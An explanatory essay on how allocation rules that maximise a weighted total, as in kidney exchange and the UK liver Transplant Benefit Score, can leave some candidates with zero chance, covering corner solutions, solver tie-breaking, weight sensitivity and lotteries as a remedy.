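# How optimising a weighted social objective can leave some people with no chance

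## What does it mean for an optimised rule to leave someone with no chance?

An allocation rule decides who receives a good when there is too little to go round. Many such rules work by optimisation. Each possible recipient has a number for how much benefit the good would bring, and a computer searches for the allocation with the largest total. Kidney exchange programmes use software of this kind to choose transplants, and some job schedulers and recommender systems use the same idea. Such a rule can leave some people with no chance of receiving the good, including people whose case for it is almost as strong as the winner's.

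Suppose two patients could both use the same donor organ. The first patient's benefit counts for 1.00 and the second's for 0.99, perhaps because doctors expect a transplant to give the second patient slightly fewer years of life. A rule that maximises total benefit gives the organ to the first patient, and would make the same choice for a thousand more identical pairs. The reported total for each pair would be 1.00 whether the second patient's benefit were 0.99, 0.60 or 0.01, so the total doesn't show how close the second patient came to getting the organ.

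Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, discuss a very similar pair of patients, with survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Always choosing the patient with the higher probability leaves the other with "no chance at all", even though the difference could easily be smaller than the error in the estimates.

### The terms

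Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first patient gets the organ and 0 if not, and let $x_2$ do the same for the second. The rule solves

$$\max\; 1.00\,x_1 + 0.99\,x_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_1 + x_2 \le 1.$$

The sum on the left is the objective, the quantity that the system maximises. The numbers 1.00 and 0.99 are weights. Each weight multiplies one person's benefit before the rule adds the benefits up. The inequality is a constraint, a condition that every allocation must meet (here, that there is only one organ). An allocation that meets all the constraints is feasible. The example has three feasible allocations, since the organ can go to the first patient, the second, or nobody.

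A weight differs from a claim. Jain and colleagues follow the philosopher John Broome in defining a claim as a reason for a person to have a good that others owe to that person, so that ignoring it is unfair. Two patients who have waited equally long might have equal claims but get different weights from a formula, and only the weights enter the sum.

A lottery is a probability distribution over feasible allocations, one of which is then drawn. A person's selection probability, or chance, is the combined probability of the allocations that give them the good. If the first patient gets the organ with probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$, the expected total is $0.99 + 0.01p$. This increases linearly with $p$, so it is highest at $p = 1$, where the second patient's chance is zero (the same geometry produces zeros in much larger problems). A fair coin would lower the expected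 total from 1.00 to 0.995.

On this definition, even the maximising rule is a lottery, though a degenerate one that puts all its probability on a single allocation. In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning prefers to reserve the word for a procedure designed to give a particular spread of chances. It matters to Henning's argument that some ways of choosing are not lotteries, because Henning doubts that anyone has a moral duty to hold one.

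Judging an allocation ex ante means looking at people's chances before the draw. Judging it ex post means looking at who has what afterwards. A coin toss makes the two patients equal ex ante, but ex post one of them has the organ and the other does not. The only allocation that treats them equally ex post is the one that wastes the organ. (Broome accepts the implication: *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his view that fairness is complete if all candidates get the same amount, even none.)

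The two standards can also conflict when there is enough to go round. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations* (2021) points out that if two people could have one item each, giving both items to the winner of a coin toss would be fair ex ante but unfair ex post. A lottery changes people's chances, but it cannot repair that kind of unfairness. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves, for goods that arrive one at a time, that if a randomised rule can guarantee some level of fairness in every possible outcome, a rule without randomness can too.

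### Four ways to go without

Kidney exchange makes a good test case because people can miss out for quite different reasons. A patient with a willing but incompatible donor joins a pool of other such pairs, and the programme looks for swaps in which each donor gives to somebody else's patient. After any matching run, the patients without a kidney may include:

- someone who had a real chance, perhaps a good one, and received nothing this time;
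- someone whose chance was low, say one in fifty, because many others were competing or because the rule favours stronger cases;
- someone who had no chance because no donor in the pool was compatible, so that no rule could have helped;
- someone who had no chance because the rule never picks them, although a feasible set of swaps would have given them a kidney.

Only the last of these people is excluded, meaning that they could feasibly have received the good but had zero probability of being selected. The cases are easy to confuse. *Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems* (2023) predicts that every patient who misses out will see a single fixed exchange plan as unfair, and proposes drawing a plan at random from a pool instead. The prediction is probably right, but the draw does not help a patient with no compatible donor, and a patient who loses the draw still does not get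 a kidney.

It takes some calculation to tell whether the good could not have reached a person or the objective excluded them. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) provides most of it. Its method solves the optimisation problem once, then again for each person with that person's result forced to flip, which takes at most $n+1$ runs for $n$ people. For someone the original solution left out, if the forced problem has no solution, the good could not have reached that person. If it has a solution with a lower total, the objective excludes the person. If it reaches the same total, the person lost only on a tie-break. Because the paper is about ties, it groups the first two cases together as people whom no optimal solution selects, but the difference between them matters a great deal for fairness. In the two-patient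 example, forcing $x_2 = 1$ gives a feasible allocation with a lower total, 0.99, so the objective excludes the second patient.

An optimised rule can leave someone with no chance even when everyone has the same weight. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) gives an example with four equally weighted patients. Patients 1 and 2 can swap donors, or patients 2, 3 and 4 can swap in a ring, but patient 2 can take part in only one of these exchanges. A rule that maximises the number of transplants always chooses the three-way exchange, so patient 1 never gets a kidney. This happens because the other exchange helps two people alongside patient 2 instead of one, regardless of how much patient 1 needs a kidney.

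An optimised rule can leave someone with no chance even when the objective is not the cause. Demeulemeester and colleagues describe a school with three places and five applicants, two of them twins who will only enrol together. Four ways of filling the places tie for best: the twins with any one of the other three children, or those three without the twins. A lottery that gives the last option a 40% probability and the others 20% each would give every child a 60% chance. The researchers ran the problem on two commercial optimisation programs, Gurobi and CPLEX, with their default settings. Both always returned the solution without the twins, regardless of the order of the variables, although the objective contained no preference against twins. So "the rule" has to mean the whole procedure, including how the software breaks ties.

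### Chances depend on what one holds fixed

A person's chance depends on which facts are held fixed, so it can rise from zero when those facts change. For example, the UK programme holds a matching run four times a year, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme*, and new pairs join between runs. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient has no chance in January's pool, but that each of the next four runs has an independent one-in-five probability of selecting her, depending on who joins. Her chance is zero if January's pool is held fixed, but $1 - 0.8^4$, or about 59%, over the next four runs.

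Waiting for the next run may help someone who had no chance because of an unlucky mix of people in one pool. If the cause is a lasting trait, such as antibodies that rule out most donors, the problem tends to recur. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) warns that a programme that only maximises the number of transplants in each run could repeatedly pass over hard-to-match recipients.

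One person's chance under a single rule can vary widely depending on which draws are counted, as in a case from the philosopher Gerard Vong that Le Blevennec (2023) examines in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*. Sailors A and B fall overboard, and the ship has a single buoy. B wins a fair draw, but before anyone throws the buoy, C and D fall in too. On Vong's reading of Broome, the crew should now hold a second draw among B, C and D, since A has already had a turn. A's chance was 1/2 in the first draw and zero in the second. Over the whole episode it was 1/6, because A would have had to win the first draw and then a three-way second one. All three figures are correct. Vong objects that, overall, C and D each get a 1/3 chance, twice that of A or B, merely because they fell in later.

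The number of decision-makers matters in the same way. An applicant with no chance at one company may do well at another, unless both use the same screening model. More than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor, according to a figure cited by Jain and colleagues. They measure the resulting risk with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people rejected by every decision-maker they face. Because that rate counts rejections, it will include some people who had a chance everywhere but were unlucky.

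Ignorance is a different matter. Before the organ goes to the patient with weight 1.00, neither patient may know which of them that is, and each could sensibly put the odds at fifty-fifty. That does not give the second patient a chance under the rule. Henning compares a rescuer who will toss a coin with one who will save the person whose name is already on a slip of paper. To someone who does not know the name, the prospects look the same, yet merely being in the dark about a settled choice is not a chance in the sense that defenders of lotteries care about. (Henning's own conclusion is that the coin adds nothing of value, which is an argument against those defenders.)

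In *Good Reasons for Losers*, Spiekermann uses a coin that has landed under a cup to distinguish an observer's probability from objective chance. For the observer, the probability of heads is still one half, but the objective chance is now either 0 or 1. Likewise, an optimiser with fixed weights and no random step gives each person an objective chance of either 0 or 1, even if an observer doesn't know which. Spiekermann also thinks that a genuine draw can become too old to justify a decision to the loser. Suppose an official settled a dispute between two fifty-year-olds by looking up the lottery numbers they drew as university applicants. The original draw was random, but "you could easily have won" would be a poor justification to give the loser, whose whole adult life had followed from that number.

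Some awkward cases fall in between, such as the US draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970. Wasserman (1996), in *Let them Eat Chances*, cites Jon Elster's account of how these were challenged because the lots seemed badly mixed. Nobody appears to have known, or even suspected, whom the poor mixing favoured. Our view of such a draw depends on whether unpredictability is enough to make it fair. An optimiser is usually a simpler case, because anyone with the weights and the code can work out the winner in advance.

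### Why the zeros go unnoticed

Organisations that share out scarce goods mostly publish totals. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) reports 4,602 organ transplants for 2025/26 and 8,280 people on the active waiting list at the end of that year. Readers cannot tell from these totals whether everyone on the list had some chance of a transplant or some had none.

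Rates for groups come closer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2024) records that 48% of the recipients in the UK kidney sharing scheme's matching runs between April 2020 and March 2024 received a transplant through the scheme. The report also divides recipients by calculated reaction frequency, roughly the percentage of donors whose tissue a patient's antibodies would react against. Of the 466 recipients with a frequency below 10%, who are the easiest to match, 264 (57%) received a transplant, compared with 2 of the 93 at 100%.

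Even a gap this large does not show what chance each person had. Each of the 93 may have had a chance of about 2%, or two may have had excellent chances and the other 91 none. In the second case, most of the 91 may have had no compatible donor in any pool, which would be a misfortune rather than an exclusion. The table cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it is not evidence that the matching software excluded anybody. Fairness measures based on groups have the same limitation. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025), for example, compares average selection rates within subgroups, and a group's average is the same whether everyone in it has a 50% chance or half are certain to be selected and half are certain not to be.

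Chang and colleagues show that two methods can arrange the same number of transplants but give some patients very different chances. They built 25 test pools from real exchange data, each with 200 patient-donor pairs and ten donors who had no patient of their own. They compared ordinary solver runs with a leximin lottery, which raises the lowest chance of selection as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Both methods chose only among plans that reached the maximum number of patients, so the number of transplants was identical. But pairs that the ordinary runs were practically certain to leave out had about a one-in-five chance under the lottery.

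The researchers also simulated 25 months of arrivals, using swaps between two pairs and weights like those in real programmes. The ordinary runs matched 1,243.5 pairs on average and the leximin rule 1,243.4. The average wait fell slightly, from 3.71 months to 3.52, but those averages cover only the pairs who found a match, so they leave out any patient who waits all 25 months without getting a kidney.

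Once we find that a rule gives someone no chance, we still have to ask whether that is unfair to them and whether giving them a chance is worth any resulting loss of benefit. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that it can be unfair even when no other allocation would produce a larger total. The loss varies from case to case. The lottery did not reduce the number of transplants in Chang and colleagues' test pools, and a coin toss between the patients at 1.00 and 0.99 reduces the expected benefit by half a percent. For two patients with survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a coin toss would cut the expected number of survivors roughly in half.

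## Why does maximising a weighted sum leave some people at zero?

Suppose five patients need a treatment and a hospital has enough for two. Their weights are 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Treating patients 1 and 2 gives the largest total, 1.99. If the hospital instead drew two names at random, each patient would have a 40% chance, and the expected total would be $0.4 \times 4.90 = 1.96$. The maximising rule therefore leaves three people with no chance in order to raise the expected total by 0.03, or about 1.5%.

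It may seem odd that such small differences in weight lead all the way to zero and not to, say, a 35% chance. Write $p_1$ to $p_5$ for the five chances, which add up to 2 if the hospital uses both treatments. The expected total is

$$1.00\,p_1 + 0.99\,p_2 + 0.98\,p_3 + 0.97\,p_4 + 0.96\,p_5.$$

If we start from the draw out of a hat and move one percentage point of chance from patient 3 to patient 2, the expected total rises by 0.0001. Each further point adds the same amount, up to the fortieth and last, because every point of patient 3's chance has the same weight in the formula. Any transfer from a patient with a lower weight to one with a higher weight also raises the total by a fixed amount per point. The total therefore keeps rising with such transfers until patients 1 and 2 are certain of treatment and nobody else has any chance.

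Narrowing the gaps between the weights makes each transfer worth less but doesn't change the final allocation. With weights of 1.0000, 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9997 and 0.9996, the draw would reduce the total by only 0.015%, yet the maximising rule would still give patients 3, 4 and 5 no chance. In general, if there are $k$ identical treatments for $n$ people and no two weights are equal, the $k$ people with the highest weights are certain to be treated and the other $n-k$ have no chance. If such a rule fills 100 places from 1,000 applicants, 900 have no chance, however close their scores.

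### Why the maximum is at a corner

The argument doesn't depend on adding up weights. Take any problem with a finite list of feasible allocations, and give each allocation $s$ a score $V_s$ by whatever formula you like. A lottery that picks allocation $s$ with probability $\lambda_s$ has an expected score of

$$\sum_s \lambda_s V_s, \quad \text{where } \lambda_s \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_s \lambda_s = 1.$$

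A lottery's expected score is a weighted average of the scores of the allocations it might pick, so it cannot exceed the highest of those scores. At least one allocation therefore scores as well as the lottery or better. If one allocation scores higher than all the others, any lottery that sometimes picks a different one has a lower expected score than that allocation.

With one treatment and three patients, the possible lotteries form a triangle. Each corner gives the treatment to one patient for certain, and the equal lottery is the point in the middle. The expected score is like a flat sheet tilted above the triangle, so it is always highest above a corner, or along a whole edge if two corners tie for highest. The five-patient problem has ten such corners, one for each pair of patients.

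Philosophers know the same result as an argument against making decisions by coin toss. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, states it for any value function $V$ that is convex, meaning that a mixture of two options is never worth more than the corresponding average of their values:

$$V(r\delta_1 + (1-r)\delta_2) \le r\,V(\delta_1) + (1-r)\,V(\delta_2).$$

Expected utility satisfies this with equality, so someone who maximises it may toss a coin between options that tie for best but never has to. Icard does think randomness is sometimes useful, for example to an agent with limited memory or against an opponent who will find out your strategy before choosing their own, but neither reason has much to do with the hospital.

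Icard's argument also assumes that an action is worth the same whether someone chose it outright or a coin picked it. This is reasonable for a driver wondering whether to skip a stop sign (Icard's opening example), but it is exactly what a defender of lotteries would deny. On Broome's view, a patient who loses a fair draw has less to complain of than one who never had a chance, even though neither gets the treatment. So the corner result tells us what follows if only outcomes matter, and leaves open whether only outcomes do matter. (John Harsanyi's theorem in favour of weighted sums relies on a closely related assumption, which is the one that Diamond attacked.)

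### Diminishing returns have to apply to chances

Economists often build a concern for equality into a welfare function by making it concave, so that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. This works well when the good is divisible. If the hospital had two litres of a medicine and the first few drops did the most for each patient, sharing it out would produce the largest total benefit. Hu and Chen (2019) assume such diminishing returns in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* when they describe a planner who divides a budget among people.

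A treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't get is different. Let $x$ be 1 for a patient who gets it and 0 for one who doesn't, and let $f$ be any function at all, however sharply it bends. Then

$$f(x) = f(0) + \bigl(f(1) - f(0)\bigr)\,x.$$

The formula holds at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, the only values $x$ can take, so the shape of the curve between them makes no difference. Taking expectations gives $f(0) + (f(1)-f(0))\,p$, which is a straight line in the patient's chance $p$, so the maximum is again at a corner. For instance, if the hospital replaced each patient's benefit with its square root, the five weights would become 1.000, 0.995, 0.990, 0.985 and 0.980. These weights are closer together, but the hospital would still choose patients 1 and 2 every time.

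Applying a concave function to lifespans before adding them up can change which patient is treated, if the patients would live to different ages without treatment. Suppose one patient will live to 40 without treatment and 50 with it, and another to 60 without and 71 with. Adding up years favours the second patient, who gains 11 years against the first patient's 10. Adding up the square roots of their lifespans favours the first, whose gain is about 0.75 against 0.68. Many people would think this an improvement, since the first patient stands to lose more of an ordinary life. But the second patient now has no chance of treatment, as the first had none when we added up years.

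Scoring the whole outcome for equality does not help either. Every way of using both treatments leaves two patients treated and three untreated, so any measure of inequality that ignores which patient is which gives the same score to all ten possible pairs. A rule that maximises the outcome of the worst-off patient has the same problem, because the worst-off patient always gets nothing.

The result changes if the concave function applies to the chances themselves. Suppose the hospital maximises $\sum_i w_i \sqrt{p_i}$, where $w_i$ is patient $i$'s weight. The best chances are then proportional to the squares of the weights, which gives 41.6%, 40.8%, 40.0%, 39.2% and 38.4%. Small differences in weight now produce small differences in chance, and the expected total is still 1.961. Nobody ends up at zero because the square root curve is infinitely steep there, so raising patient 5's chance slightly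 above zero adds more to the objective than taking the same amount from another patient removes.

So it matters whether one averages over the lottery before or after applying the welfare function. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, study this for a family of welfare functions that runs from the plain average to the minimum, in problems where goods arrive one at a time. They call $W(\mathbb{E}[u])$, the welfare of people's expected benefits, the ex ante objective, and $\mathbb{E}[W(u)]$, the expected welfare of what people actually get, the ex post one. For the plain average the two are identical. For the minimum they can be far apart. If we count a treatment as 1 for each of the five patients, the draw out of a hat scores 0.4 ex ante and 0 ex post. (Dütting and colleagues allow each good to be split, so in their model an ex post objective can still lead to sharing.)

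A slightly concave function of the chances may still leave someone at zero, however. For example, $p - 0.005p^2$ is concave like $\sqrt{p}$, but its slope falls only from 1 at $p=0$ to 0.99 at $p=1$. If it replaces $\sqrt{p}$, the last bit of patient 2's chance is worth $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$ per unit and the first bit of patient 3's is worth 0.98, so patient 3 stays at zero. Some objectives, such as the Nash product, avoid leaving anyone at zero whatever the weights, because the product is zero if anyone's chance is zero.

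### Changing the weights moves the zero

Adjusting the weights to include one person can exclude another. Suppose the hospital decides it has undervalued patient 5 and raises that patient's weight from 0.96 to 1.01. The best pair is now patients 5 and 1, with a total of 2.01. Patient 2, who was certain of treatment, now has no chance, although nothing about patient 2 has changed.

Patient 5's chance stays at zero as the weight rises through 0.97 and 0.98, then jumps to one as it passes 0.99. A bonus meant to help patient 5 has no effect until it is large enough to push somebody else out.

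A planner with enough freedom to choose the weights can justify almost any decision. Hu and Chen consider a classifier, a program that sorts people into a yes group and a no group, trained to make as few errors as possible. They prove that whatever decisions the classifier makes, a planner maximising weighted welfare would make the same ones under some set of weights. Their proof sets each person's weight in inverse proportion to what that person gains. For an all-or-nothing good, this makes everyone's weighted gain equal, so the classifier's decisions are optimal, but so is every other way of handing out the same number of goods. The planner has to weight one group of winners above everyone else to make choosing them the only optimal decision.

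The hospital can likewise choose weights that favour any of the ten pairs, including patients 4 and 5. It can also choose weights that make all the pairs tie, in which case a lottery among them is as good as any fixed choice. But no weights make a lottery better than every fixed choice.

### What happens in a tie

If all five patients had a weight of 1, every pair would have a total of 2, so choosing a pair by lottery would not lower the total. But an optimisation program normally returns just one solution, so the tie between pairs has to be broken somehow.

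Demeulemeester and colleagues sort people into three groups by looking at all the solutions that tie for best:

- the always group, whom every optimal solution selects;
- the never group, whom no optimal solution selects;
- the sometimes group, whom some optimal solutions select and others don't.

With the original weights, patients 1 and 2 are in the always group and the other three are in the never group. With equal weights, all five are in the sometimes group. A lottery restricted to optimal solutions can change only the chances of people in the sometimes group.

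In the example of the school choosing between the twins and other children, the problem is to maximise $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ while keeping the same sum at or below 3, where $x_1$ stands for the twins. All five children are in the sometimes group, yet Gurobi 9.1.1 and CPLEX 12.9 never picked the twins. The lottery that gives every child a 60% chance selects the three single children with probability $q$ and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three solutions. The twins' chance is then $1-q$, and each single child's is $q + (1-q)/3$. These are equal when $q = 0.4$.

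Picking one of the four solutions with equal probability would not have the same effect. The twins appear in three of the four and would get in 75% of the time, while each single child would get in 50% of the time. Demeulemeester and colleagues doubt that appearing in more solutions justifies a better chance. In some other problems, equal chances are impossible. In their example with four people, the optimal solutions are to select person 1 alone, persons 2 and 3, or persons 2 and 4. Person 2's chance is the sum of person 3's and person 4's, so persons 2, 3 and 4 can't all have the same chance unless it is zero, and then person 1 is always chosen. A lottery over the three solutions can still give everybody at least a one-in-three chance.

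Ties are common in practice, at least when the objective is a simple count. Demeulemeester and colleagues simulated kidney exchanges with 70 patient-donor pairs, aiming to arrange as many transplants as possible, and found an average of 29.5 patients in the sometimes group. Which of them got a kidney depended on the software. Chang and colleagues say that current programmes leave this choice to the "whims of solvers".

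The choice among optimal solutions can depend on trivial details. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2020), in *Fair-by-design matching*, point out that the result may depend on the order in which an algorithm goes through a list, such as alphabetical order or date of application. They add that the bias exists even when nobody can tell in advance whom it favours. Programmers also speed up solvers with shortcuts that discard some solutions as redundant, and Demeulemeester and colleagues warn that these shortcuts can remove optimal solutions that a fair lottery would need. According to *Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems*, auctions for bundles of goods have had legal repercussions when a bidder got something in one optimal assignment and nothing in another.

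The evidence is mixed on whether shuffling the list before each run fixes this. In the school example the order makes no difference. Demeulemeester and colleagues tried both shuffling and adding small random amounts to the weights in kidney exchanges. In almost all the problems with 70 pairs, the patient in the sometimes group who was least likely to be selected had under 5% of the minimum chance that the best lottery could guarantee. Chang and colleagues got more encouraging results. They shuffled the constraints as well as the variables, and the resulting chances were broadly similar to those from their leximin lottery, which shifted only a further 2.7% of the selections towards the pairs least likely to be matched. The two findings may be compatible, since the overall spread of chances can look reasonable while a few patients remain close to zero. The teams also used different data and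 different formulations of the problem, so it would be unwise to rely on shuffling without checking the chances it produces.

Ties are the only problem when a kidney exchange allows only two-way swaps and counts every patient equally. If the chosen plan leaves out a patient who could swap with another patient, Ann, then Ann must already be in a swap, say with Bill, because otherwise the plan could have added one more. Pairing Ann with the left-out patient instead of Bill gives the same number of transplants. So every patient with a possible partner is in at least one optimal plan, and only patients for whom no swap exists are in the never group. García-Soriano and Bonchi prove the stronger result that even the lottery that does most for the worst-off matches as many people as possible.

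This fails if Bill has a higher weight than the patient who replaces him. It also fails with three-way exchanges, which is why patient 1 has no chance in Chang and colleagues' example with four patients.

### Small errors in the weights

Whether two people tie can depend on how many decimal places their weights are given to. Rounded to one decimal place, all five patients' weights are 1.0, so all five belong to the sometimes group. With two decimal places, three of them have no chance.

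Demeulemeester and colleagues allow for this by extending their test to near-optimal solutions, whose totals are within a chosen fraction of the best. The calculation for the five patients is short enough to show in full.

| Patient | Weight | Chance under the maximising rule | Best total if the rule did the opposite | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.97 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.5% |
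| 3 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.98 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | 1.97 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0 | 1.96 | 1.5% |

If the hospital treated totals within 1.6% of the best as equally good, nobody would be in the always group or the never group. The loss in the last column is more informative than the chance. Patients 3 and 5 both have no chance, but patient 5's loss is three times as large, so patient 5 is further from getting one.

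Hospitals rarely know weights to within 1.6%. Suppose the true weights are those in the table, and doctors estimate each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.02. They will then estimate a higher weight for patient 3 than for patient 2 about 36% of the time. When they do, patient 2 can lose certain treatment to patient 3, so an error of a percentage point or two in an estimate can change each patient's chance of treatment by 100 percentage points.

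Scores that combine several criteria have the same weakness. *The General Stability of Ranking* (Chen and Jagadish, 2026) describes a committee that ranks job candidates by aptitude and experience. Candidate A scores 97 and 95, B scores 99 and 89, and C scores 84 and 94. If aptitude counts for 70% of the total, A beats B by 96.4 to 96.0. If it counts for 80%, B beats A by 97.0 to 96.6. If there is only one job, who gets it depends on whether aptitude counts for more or less than 75%, and it's hard to imagine a good reason for choosing 74% over 76%. C scores lower than A on both criteria, so C can't come first under any weighting.

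Chen and Jagadish propose measuring how fragile a ranking is by the share of acceptable weightings that give the same or a similar result. If every weighting is acceptable, A comes first under about 80% of them and B under the other 20%. They caution that a stable ranking isn't necessarily the right one. The measure also doesn't account for mistakes in the scores themselves, which may be the larger problem.

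Jain and colleagues report that in a census dataset often used to test income predictions, 95% of people have a set of recorded features found among both high earners and low earners. No formula based only on those features can tell such people apart. Two equally accurate models can also disagree about a particular person, and adding one other person's record to the training data, or removing one, can sometimes reverse a prediction.

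One could require the selection rule to be stable, meaning that small changes in the data can't change its result much. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) shows that when the data leave the order uncertain, a stable rule for choosing the top $k$ candidates may have to return more than $k$ names. For the hospital, this might mean a shortlist of four patients for two treatments. The shortlist is probably a more accurate picture of what the doctors know, but they still need a way to choose two of the four.

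A hospital that only wants the largest expected total has no reason to hold a lottery just because it is uncertain about the weights. If the weights are uncertain but don't depend on the draw, the expected total is $\sum_i \mathbb{E}[w_i]\,p_i$, with each weight replaced by its average. This is also a straight-line function of the chances, so the best choice is still to treat the two patients with the highest average weights every time. Icard makes the same point about Bayesian decision-makers in general, who put their uncertainty into probabilities and then maximise as before. Jain and colleagues' case for lotteries therefore depends on a premise about fairness. They argue that acting on an estimate as though it were certain is unfair to the people it gets wrong, because a fixed rule makes them bear all the harm from the mistake.

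## How do weights and scores decide who misses out on organ transplants?

The UK allocates many of its donated livers by a strict ranking based on uncertain estimates. Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score, an estimate of how much longer someone would live with that liver than without a transplant. If the patient's doctors turn the liver down, NHS Blood and Transplant offers it to the next patient in the ranking. The waiting list is fairly short, with 584 adults on the active list at the end of March 2025, according to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*.

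The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals the scheme could have pursued. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, which reduces deaths on the waiting list. Ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit subtracts predicted survival without a transplant from predicted survival with one, so it favours patients who would soon die without a transplant but do well with one. Before 2018, livers went to regional centres, which chose patients mainly by need, but the new scheme ranks by benefit.

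### The five-year cap

The score comes from two statistical models that use 28 facts about the donor and the patient. One model predicts survival on the waiting list, and the other predicts survival after a transplant. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, point out that both predictions stop at five years. If $T_0$ is the number of years a patient would live without a transplant and $T_1$ the number with one, the score is in effect

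$$\mathbb{E}[\min(T_1, 5)] - \mathbb{E}[\min(T_0, 5)].$$

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 more years without a liver transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 more year without and 12 with. Over their whole lives, the 30-year-old would gain 37 years and the 65-year-old 11. If we count only the next five years, the gains are 2 years and 4 years, so the 65-year-old gets the liver.

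If a new drug let the 30-year-old live for 60 years after the transplant, their score would still be 2. It would rise only if they got sicker. The 30-year-old would overtake the 65-year-old only when the 30-year-old's expected survival without a transplant fell below one year.

A patient group made this objection through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It warned that "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that children and small adults had priority for small livers, while other young adults would have to compete with everyone else. The designers seem to have chosen five years because they had data for that period but not for longer ones.

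The cap also makes predicting survival after a transplant much less useful. About 85% of patients survive for five years afterwards, so the second model predicts roughly 4.5 years for almost everyone. As Narayanan and colleagues observe, the score then mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant. A scheme designed around benefit therefore ranks people largely by need.

PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups on the National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS), also says that the cap underestimates the benefit to younger people. (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts.) The statement cites a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. The researchers began with 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. They kept the 1,808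 who had complete records and were ill enough to join the waiting list. They then combined these people's results with representative synthetic data and calculated the scores.

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
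| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

UKELD is an older score that measures the severity of liver disease from blood tests. The two age groups were equally ill by this measure and by two measures from other countries, but the older group's median benefit score was nearly twice as high.

Almost all of the difference comes from the predictions for life without a transplant, which are 598 days apart, while the predictions for life with a transplant are only 26 days apart. The cap therefore explains only part of the difference. The waiting-list model predicts that older patients will die sooner than younger ones with equally severe disease, and the cap then leaves out the extra decades that would have counted in the younger patients' favour.

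Some older patients could reach a score that made an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients had to be much more ill, with a UKELD above 60. The American scheme and the one run by Eurotransplant, which covers several European countries, did not prioritise by age.

The study modelled scores rather than recording who received livers. The researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predicted benefits inaccurate. Still, the gap between the age groups is hard to attribute to chance, and it's in the direction the patient group predicted in 2015.

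### Can a younger patient come first?

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She learned of the score by accident, and used an online calculator that a surgeon's research team had built to work out how it affected people like her. Her doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal.

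Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that if you are under 45, however ill, "it is impossible for you to score high enough" to get priority. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score. Another 285 people in that age group had received liver-only transplants by other routes.

The reply shows that Trivedi's claim is false if taken literally. It doesn't show that younger patients had a fair chance, because it omits how many were waiting and how ill the 133 had become before they ranked first. The modelling study suggests that many would have had to become very ill. A 30-year-old with moderately severe disease might have no realistic chance of an offer through the score until her condition worsens, even though 133 others of about her age have had one.

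She might still get a liver another way, as about two-thirds of the recipients aged 17 to 39 in NHS Blood and Transplant's figures did. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped are not allocated by the national ranking but go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, calls this route a "lifeline" for some patients with the disease, because doctors can use it to make up for low scores. So a person whose score gives them no chance of a liver can still have a reasonable chance under the system as a whole.

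The scheme uses a lottery to send some livers to patients with variant syndromes, conditions for which the survival models are a poor guide. One such patient had itching so severe that she could not sleep or hold down a job. The scheme ranks these patients by waiting time and sends a random 10% of the livers that reach this stage to their list. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, this applied to 491 of 4,910 livers. The random step gives the group a chance that a single ranking by predicted survival might not.

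A patient who ranks second for a liver can still be offered it, because centres often decline offers. The review found a median of two offers to named patients per donor. Offers were spread unevenly among patients. Those who received any had a median of two, but 69 had 11 or more and one had 34. A fixed ranking tends to produce this pattern, since a patient who ranks first for one liver and doesn't receive it will probably rank near the top for the next.

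### Patients with cancer

The score had a different flaw for people with liver cancer. Its designers had used separate data to build the waiting-list models for people with and without cancer. Researchers compared the models' predictions and found that a patient with cancer was predicted to survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. This lowered the scores of patients with cancer, and the allocation model rarely offered them livers during its first three years, excluding a suspension for COVID-19.

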